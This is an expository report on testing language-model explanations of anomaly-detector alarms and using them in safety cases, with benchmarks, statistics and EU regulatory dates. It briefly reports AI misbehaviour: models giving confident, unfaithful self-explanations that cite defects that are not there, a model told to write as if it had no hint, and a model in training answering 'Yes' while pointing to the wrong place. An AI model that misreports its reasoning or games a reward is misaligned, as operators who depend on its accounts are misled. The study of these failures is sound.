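| When did it happen? | 2–7% | 12% (Claude) | 7.9 points | 14.4 points |

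Most of the models reported an anomaly in every recording. Their typical F1 score was about 0.47, the same as always answering "anomaly" would give if the test included all 215 recordings, 83 of them normal, and the researchers weighted the score by class size. An explainer built on such a model would probably attribute every false alarm to a fault. Grok made the opposite error and classified most recordings as normal. When asked for the type of anomaly, the models were also biased towards "disk failure", much as LLaMA seems to have been biased towards pixelation.

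Giving the models a correct alarm barely helped them name the type of fault. Telling them which components were affected helped only a little, even though a list of affected disks should nearly identify a disk failure. The task may have been harder than this suggests if the models also had to distinguish single failures from simultaneous or successive ones. In practice, an explainer would have worse evidence, because the real detectors' attributions on these recordings were hardly better than random.

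The test was severe because each model had a single call, no training on the task and only a condensed version of the 171 measurements. An explainer that could consult the plant's documentation and examine one server closely might do considerably better.

Some of the faults may also have left too little trace in the recordings for anyone to identify them. The storage system is designed to tolerate failures, so when one process dies, the others take over its work. A model that answered "cannot tell" for such a recording could be right about the evidence and still be marked wrong. Engineers should therefore ask experienced operators to diagnose the same recordings. If the operators also fail, adding a sensor to the plant may help more than improving the explainer.

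### When agreement with the label is called faithfulness

*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* labels image anomalies as logical or structural without using a language model. Its labels have 73.8% agreement with the true anomaly types, but such agreement can differ greatly from faithfulness, which is how well a label reflects the detector's actual reason for raising the alarm. An evaluation of a language model's explanations could easily mistake one for the other.

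The detector combines five component scores, three of which the researchers count as logical and two as structural. They divide each score by a value that only 1% of normal images exceed, so a result above 1 is unusual for a normal image. To explain an alarm, they combine the amounts by which the logical scores exceed 1, do the same for the structural scores, and name the type with the larger result. The explanation is based on the detector's own scores, which seems a better argument for its faithfulness than the 73.8%.

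But the explanation and the detector combine those numbers differently. The overall anomaly score is

S = (Σ ŝᵢ⁶)^(1/6)

where ŝᵢ are the five rescaled scores. The sixth power makes the largest score dominate. In an invented case, the three logical scores are all 1.5 and the structural scores are 2.2 and 1.0. If the explanation simply adds up the excesses, it gets 1.5 for the logical side and 1.2 for the structural side, and reports a logical anomaly. Yet S is 2.30 with all five scores, 2.20 without the logical ones and 1.80 without the structural ones. The structural side contributed more to the alarm, so the explanation is unfaithful even though it uses the right numbers.

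Comparing the labels with the true types would not expose this error, because "logical" would count as correct if the product really had a missing part. Agreement was only 52.9% for boxes of pushpins, about what a coin toss would achieve. The explanations may still have described the detector correctly, because two of the three logical components respond to both kinds of anomaly.

An explanation can also name the correct type of anomaly but give a false reason. For bags of screws, agreement was 81.3%, yet the detector counted different numbers of nuts in two normal bags with identical contents. An explanation could therefore correctly call an anomaly logical while wrongly reporting that a nut is missing.

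### Reference answers written by a model that knew the label

A label such as "spike" or "scratch" covers only part of an explanation, so some benchmarks compare the whole text with a reference explanation. Often a language model wrote that reference after being given the answer.

Lan, Le and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind in *AXIS: Explainable Time Series Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, which is unrelated to Dutta's water-plant system of the same name. A program inserts spikes, level shifts and other anomalies into artificial time series and keeps an unaltered copy of each, so the true anomaly is known exactly. A language model writes the reference explanation. Its prompt contains the type and description of any anomaly and shows the normal value beside each actual one, but the model must base its explanation on the shape of the data without relying on the normal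 values.

One reference answer shows how the label can influence the text. The description given to the model mentions five consecutive spikes, and the answer lists five "elevated values" against a baseline of around 0.7: 2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.71. The fifth value is at the baseline, so an explainer that accurately reported four high values would disagree with the reference and could lose marks.

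Lan and colleagues had another language model score the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with these references. Human experts also rated answers to 140 questions, with two experts per question, but the questionnaires also included the expected answer. Agreement between the human and automatic ratings is weaker support than it seems, because an error in a reference could affect both.

On open-ended questions, AXIS scored 3.02 and GPT-4o, working from a plot, scored 2.68. Some of the difference may come from style, because the researchers trained part of AXIS to produce explanations like the references. The prompt specifies the stretch of data to explain and no detector raises an alarm, so a high score cannot show that a system explains a detector faithfully.

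In *MMR-AD*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used informed explanations on a much larger scale. They collected 127,137 images of industrial products from 14 public datasets. For each image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B described comparing the product with a normal example and deciding whether it was defective. If there was a defect, the researchers gave the model the defect's type and coordinates and drew a red box around it in the image. They instructed the model to write as if it had received no hint.

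The researchers kept an account of a defective product only if the boxes in its final answer nearly matched those in the hints and the labels were similar. This check ensures that the model copied the answer correctly. Human annotators also checked that the reasoning matched the answer, but an account can pass both checks and still describe an inspection that the model could not have carried out.

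Yao and colleagues also tested the same model without the hints. The table compares it with others on two of the datasets, MVTecAD and VisA. "Verdict" is how accurately each model decided whether the product was defective, and "location" is how accurately it found the defects. The location test was lenient, because a predicted box counted if its overlap with the true box was at least a tenth of the area they covered together.

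| Model | MVTecAD verdict | MVTecAD location | VisA verdict | VisA location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.9% | 36.4% | 70.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 41.8% | 65.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 34.4% | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| Anomaly-R1 | 88.8% | 66.3% | 74.9% | 36.4% |

The model that wrote the reference explanations usually failed to locate the defects without help. Its confident accounts of finding them are therefore poor evidence of how anyone would do so, although they may describe the defects well enough.

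The large gap between verdict and location is also a reason to be cautious about self-explanations. In one example, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both correctly judged a product defective, but blamed protruding copper that wasn't there and overlooked a severe cut. Scoring only their verdicts would have counted both as right.

The reference texts are still useful for training. Yao and colleagues used them to train Anomaly-R1, a much smaller model, and tested it on datasets it had not been trained on. Removing the reasoning from the training texts lowered its verdict accuracy on MVTecAD from 88.8% to 81.3%. During training, they noticed the model answering "Yes" while pointing to the wrong place. Rewarding those answers would have reinforced wrong reasons, so they added a penalty for each defect the model failed to locate.

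Engineers who inject their own faults can avoid most of these problems by scoring explanations against the injection record. The record lists what they changed, where, when and by how much, so they can check an explanation's claims about those facts regardless of its style. If they also want reference explanations, these should be written by people who have not seen the record, using the same data the explainer receives. If those people cannot find the fault, the reference should say so.

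### Faults that nobody injected

Engineers can inject only faults they have thought of, so tests may miss the most important fault a plant will face. Training that raises an explainer's score on known faults can also make it worse at recognising new ones. Pohland and Tomlin's fine-tuned explainer learned stock sentences for six causes. If a crack in the lens lowered the competency score, the explainer would probably give one of those six causes, since it was not trained to answer "none of these".

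Yao and colleagues listed the possible defects for each product in Anomaly-R1's prompt and added that other minor differences did not count as anomalies. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% on MVTecAD and from 74.9% to 79.0% on VisA. The list came from the benchmark's labels, so every defect in the test belonged to a listed type. In a factory, the same instruction could lead the model to dismiss the first small sign of a new defect.

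Suppose an explainer names the right cause for a share A of the faults in a test, and a share u of the alarms in service come from other faults. Its overall accuracy on real faults then lies between

(1 − u) × A and (1 − u) × A + u

With A = 98% and u = 20%, the range is 78% to 98%. An explainer that can name only the tested faults falls at the bottom of that range. Injecting the same faults another thousand times would give a better estimate of A but would not narrow the range.

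Even for known faults, A depends on how common each fault is. Pohland and Tomlin used equal numbers of images for the six causes. If nearly all of a camera's alarms came from changes in brightness, the original explainer's accuracy on the lunar data without counterfactuals would be close to 1%, not 19%. Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. Stanzione and colleagues ran every experiment with the same workload and usually made components fail instantly, whereas a real disk may deteriorate for weeks while demand on the system changes.

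Engineers can partly test how an explainer handles unfamiliar faults by leaving some faults out of its training. They could fine-tune it on five of six kinds of image damage and test it on the sixth, counting "unfamiliar cause" as a right answer and any of the five trained causes as wrong. They should repeat this with each kind left out, because some will resemble the others more closely. This would show whether the explainer can recognise that a cause is not one it was trained on, although the left-out fault is still one that somebody thought of.

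Real faults provide the remaining evidence, as long as the people who investigate them have not read the explanation. A mechanic who has just read "worn bearing" will look at the bearing first, and may well find some wear on an old pump whether or not it caused the alarm.

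## What the explanation may support in a safety case

Developers might use explanations to support any of four claims in a safety case, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What explanations contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations help engineers find faults in the detector | Faults that engineers found this way and confirmed on the detector | Leads to follow up |
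| The detector raises alarms for the right reasons | Faithful attributions for many alarms, and expert judgement of which reasons are right | Part of the evidence |
| The detector is reliable | Rates of missed faults and false alarms | Nothing |
| Explanations help operators respond | A trial with and without explanations, plus tests of the explanations | They are what the trial tests |

### Finding faults in the detector

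The easiest claim to support is that explanations help engineers, because engineers can check everything an explanation suggests. If an explanation wrongly suggests that a detector depends on the time of day, an engineer changes the time, reruns the detector and loses perhaps an hour. An explanation method can therefore be wrong quite often and still be useful.

For an example in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict whether an intensive-care patient on a mechanical ventilator would be ready to have the tube in their windpipe removed within the next hour. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they leave it in too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia.

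The researchers had to decide whether to train a network on patients whose breathing tube had been reinserted within 48 hours of its removal. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. The researchers estimated how much each training patient had contributed to the error and found that three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had been reinserted. They then left this group out of the training data.

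This evidence is weak by itself. It concerns one test patient, and three out of 15 would mean little if a fifth of all the training patients belonged to that group. But the researchers already had a medical reason to suspect these patients, since doctors may have removed some of the tubes too early. The explanation gave them a second reason, and this kind of evidence can't do much more than that.

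A developer could test whether the explainer's text helps engineers find defects in a detector by planting defects in copies of it, such as a wrong unit or training data from a worn pump. Some engineers would look for the defects with the explainer's text and others with only the attributions. If both groups found the same number, the safety case should credit the attributions and leave the language model out.

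### Alarms for the right reasons

Jia and colleagues also used explanations to argue that the network relied on medically sensible factors. They used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's activity on a patient with its activity on a reference input, and averaged the results over the whole dataset. The five most important features were sedation level, the oxygen fraction, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. These results matched the medical literature and the expectations of the clinicians they consulted.

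The argument depends on the ranking being faithful. The researchers used a reference input with every feature set to its lowest value in the data, a combination that probably resembles no real patient. They gave technical reasons for choosing DeepLIFT but did not test the ranking itself, which they could have done by resetting the top features and rerunning the network.

Even a faithful ranking can mislead the experts who review it. Clinicians set the ventilator mode and may change it when they start to take a patient off the machine. A network that relies on the mode could then be recognising a decision a clinician has already made, and a reviewer would still approve of the feature.

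The paper's counterfactuals add to this concern. For one patient, the network scored 0.93 in favour of continued ventilation, and the researchers generated three altered records that brought the score below 0.5. All three changed the ventilator mode, lowered a pressure that clinicians set, and added a successful breathing trial.

Jia and colleagues used the same counterfactuals as evidence of robustness, because at least five of the 25 features had to change before the prediction did. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough and mark this part of their argument as unfinished. Five is the smallest number of changed features among the three records, so changing fewer might also alter the prediction.

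*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that explainability methods describe what a model does without justifying it. A justification has to go back to the decisions people made about the data and the training. The paper also warns that presenting explanations as more rigorous or complete than they are contributes to unjustified trust.

Engineers can more easily refute the claim that a detector raises alarms for the right reasons than confirm it. If a pump alarm cleared when they changed only the date stamp, that would show that the detector can respond to something irrelevant. Even a hundred sensible attributions would not establish what it will do on the next unfamiliar input. The attributions and reset tests are the evidence, and the language model's paraphrase of them adds no further evidence but may introduce errors.

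### Why explanations cannot show that a detector is reliable

An explainer covers only alarms, so a fault that raises no alarm leaves no explanation to examine. Suppose two detectors monitor the same 100 faults. Detector A catches 60 of them, and all 60 explanations are correct. Detector B catches 95, but 10 of its explanations name the wrong cause. A reviewer who read only the explanations would prefer detector A, even though it missed 40 faults and detector B missed only 5.

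No number of correct alarm explanations would reveal how many faults the detector missed. Engineers could ask the explainer why certain quiet periods raised no alarm, but to judge the answers, they would need to know which of those periods contained faults. With that information, they could calculate the miss rate directly.

Some misses are hard to anticipate. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from aerospace, rail and car companies, cites research on detectors that estimate how probable an input is. Some of these gave a high probability to inputs from outside the training distribution. Such a detector would raise no alarm for those inputs, so the operator would see no explanation either.

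In their safety argument, Jia and colleagues support the performance claim with test results alone. The neural network scored 0.923 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, while the best easily interpretable model scored 0.827. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but insufficient in a safety case, and that their own evidence would not justify using the network on patients, which would often require clinical trials.

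### An argument for operator support

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for claims about people who read explanations. The developer has to show that the explanation method gives the right kind of information and is faithful enough, that the explanation reaches the right people in the right place at the right time, and that its format suits them.

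Ward and Habli give the example of a system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis. Clinicians see the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli argue that the map is a faithful explanation by definition because it is part of how the system reaches its diagnosis. A clinician who spots an error in the map therefore has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, although the map does not show how the second network interprets it.

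The detector raises the alarm before the language model writes its explanation, so a mistake in the explanation is not evidence about the alarm. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the explanation faithfully describes why the detector raised the alarm.

For the cooling pump, the main claim could be: "For the faults in the hazard analysis, operators respond to alarms at least as well with the explainer as with the fixed template." Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, list an existing system as one source of such a standard of acceptable risk, along with published standards and the views of experts and users. Five narrower claims would support the main one:

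1. The text matches the detector evidence, according to a checker that took no part in repairing it.
2. The evidence matches the detector, according to reset tests that include randomly chosen sensors as a control.
3. On injected faults, the text names the true cause or states that it cannot tell, and almost never explains a true alarm away.
4. The text reaches the operator in time and in a form the operator can use.
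5. In a trial, operators with the explainer dismiss no more true alarms, and stop no more healthy pumps, than operators with the template.

Delseny and colleagues help with the fourth claim by considering an operator who has to take over from an automated system. The operator needs to know the situation, the reason for the handover, the remaining problem and the possible actions, but not the model's internal logic, which could even hinder them when time is short. For a pump alarm, "Strainer may be blocked; check inlet pressure before switching pumps" would probably be more useful than an accurate list of 20 attributions.

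Even if operators do better with the explainer in the trial, that result isn't enough to establish the main claim, because a trial can include only a few dozen alarms. The first three claims give a reason to expect similar results on other alarms. Whether the explainer's text is faithful still matters, because an explainer that did well by guessing the most common faults would fail when different faults became common.

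The second claim is probably the weakest. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct were "still lacking". Reset tests provide some of that evidence, and for a rule-based monitor they may be enough. For an autoencoder with 171 correlated inputs, the test result can depend on the replacement values, so a reviewer could reasonably reject that result as evidence.

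Operators in the trial will probably check more carefully than they would on a normal night shift if they know that researchers are watching. They will also be new to the explainer, whereas automation bias may get worse after months of accurate explanations. The developer could address both problems by inserting simulated alarms during normal work, perhaps six months after installation, and making some of the explanations deliberately wrong. The developer would need safeguards to stop anyone acting on a simulated alarm.

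The plant's safety case may already count the operator as a safeguard against detector errors. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to consider both human fallback and automation bias when deciding how much safety a machine-learning component must provide. If operators used to catch nine out of ten false alarms by looking at the gauges, that rate may no longer hold once they read a convincing account of a fault first, so the developer has to measure it again with the explainer running.

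### How many cases without an error

Suppose engineers inject n faults and the explainer explains none of them away. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

300 cases without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1%. A single error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. The engineers would then need about 474 cases in total, with no further errors, to get back to 1%.

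The number of error-free cases needed depends on the plant. In the invented plant where an explainer could recommend dismissing up to about 12% of true alarms and still reduce missed faults, about 25 would be enough. In the plant where that limit was less than 2%, about 170 would be needed.

These must be true alarms, since only a true alarm can be wrongly explained away. A plant that has one true alarm a month would need 25 years to collect 300 and 250 years to collect 3,000, so most of the evidence has to come from injected faults.

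The cases must also be independent. Three hundred recordings of the same blocked strainer, with slightly different noise, are closer to one case than to 300. If the hazard analysis lists 20 faults and the developer wants a limit of 1% for each, the test needs 6,000 cases, or 300 per fault.

More importantly, the limit applies only to alarms like those in the test. Engineers can't draw a representative sample of OOD inputs that nobody has seen. Delseny and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee in advance that a sample of images is representative, although some unrepresentative samples can be detected. A test of a runway camera on 3,000 images with fog, glare and dirt on the lens gives a limit only for those conditions.

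### Multiplying along the chain

An operator's response to a fault depends on several steps, so the overall result can be poor even when one step has a high success rate. In a hypothetical example, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of faults, and engineers have measured the success rates of the other steps on those alarms.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The detector raises an alarm | 90% |
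| The evidence matches the detector | 90% |
| The text matches the evidence | 96% |
| The text names the true cause | 85% |
| The operator responds correctly | 90% |

If the steps succeed or fail independently, everything goes right for

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.59

or 59% of faults. A safety case that quoted only the 96% would give a very different impression.

The relevant rate depends on the claim. If the claim is that operators learn which sensor set off the alarm, both the evidence and the text must be right, which happens for about 86% of alarms (0.90 × 0.96). If the claim is that operators learn which part failed, the relevant rate is 85%.

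Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the same rates are consistent with every step succeeding for 54.9% to 76.5% of faults. The true figure may well be above 59%, because an unfamiliar fault is likely to cause failures at several steps at once. That would still be a concern, because it would mean the explainer and the operator both do worst on unfamiliar faults. Engineers can avoid the assumption by running each injected fault through the whole chain, including the operator, and counting the final results.

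### What law and standards require

The most relevant European Union rules are Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which apply to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop it. Neither article requires a written explanation of every alarm or specifies how accurate such an explanation must be.

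These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes critical infrastructure, so a detector that protects a power station's cooling could fall under the earlier date. Pump makers have reason to check their position separately, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case.

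The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the Act's technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a developer who follows these standards will be presumed to conform with the corresponding duties. But the new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late.

The 2028 date covers only Section A of Annex I, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Civil aviation and motor vehicles are in Section B, where the Act leaves most requirements to each sector's own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that separates explanations for engineers and investigators from those for the people operating a system. In November 2025 it began consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800,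 published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components and the argument that they are safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

Much of the existing guidance does not suit a language-model explainer well. The method by Hawkins and colleagues and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues both focus on models trained on labelled examples before use. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) mention real-time explanations of autonomous driving decisions as one use of general-purpose AI, and argue that established assurance methods can be inadequate for components built on it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a newer approach from the University of York, starts from the whole system and covers both narrow AI components and those built on general-purpose models.

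### Explanations in the safety record

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a framework for putting explanations into the records that England's National Health Service already requires for its software. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not official NHS policy. The framework adds explanations when developers identify hazards, validate the model, evaluate it with clinicians, justify its release, and monitor it in use.

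In a simulated example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP values show that the model relies too much on age and white-cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The developers record this as a hazard, retrain the model and add the new SHAP values to the safety case. This is a sensible way to find faults, but only a test on unusual cases could show whether the retrained model detects them.

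Gigiu calls evidence from explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also describes it as core safety evidence. Both descriptions can be right only if other evidence could support each safety claim without the explanations. The framework is less convincing on language models because it accepts summaries of a model's written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its output. Experiments on self-explanations give little reason to rely on such summaries. Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework in a live NHS service.

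### Updates, logs and retesting

A safety case has to stay valid for as long as the system runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. This is difficult when an outside company supplies the language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that the company may update the model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot assume that the version they tested is the one in use. After an update, a test result such as three hundred cases without an error applies only to the old version.

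Engineers can store an open-weight model's file and verify before each start that it hasn't changed. They can request a fixed version of a hosted model, but the provider may eventually withdraw it. Fixing the version does not remove the variation between runs. Gigiu also recommends that developers keep versions of prompts and guardrails, since changing either can alter the explanations without any visible change in accuracy.

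The tests that engineers need to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model, its settings or the prompt | Text against evidence; injected faults; the operator trial if the texts read differently |
| Documents the model can retrieve | Text against evidence; injected faults |
| Text checker or filter | A count by hand of errors in accepted texts |
| Attribution method or its reference values | Reset tests; injected faults |
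| Detector or its threshold | Missed faults and false alarms; reset tests; injected faults |
| Sensors or the machine itself | Whether the "normal" data still describe it, then the detector tests |

Jia and colleagues recommend generating explanations again whenever the model being explained changes. When the language model that writes the explanations changes, engineers should compare the old and new versions on each type of fault, because the new one could make fewer errors overall and still start describing alarms caused by blocked strainers as harmless. Engineers can first run the new version alongside the old one and log its explanations without showing them to operators.

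A useful log contains everything needed to reconstruct an alarm: the readings, the score and threshold, the detector evidence, the full prompt, the version of every component, any rejected drafts, and the text the operator saw. It should also record what the operator did and, later, what the mechanic found. Without the rejected drafts, engineers would not notice the model getting worse, because the filter would hide its errors.

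To detect unannounced changes, the system can explain the same 50 stored alarms every night and compare the explanations with earlier ones. If the main reason changes for more alarms than ordinary variation would account for, engineers should investigate before relying on the explanations again.

Changes can also have legal consequences. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date when the AI Act's rules start to apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that installs an explainer in early 2027 and replaces its language model in 2028 would have to consider whether the replacement is a significant design change. The plant should also plan for the provider withdrawing the approved model before engineers have finished testing a replacement, when the display can go back to the fixed template.
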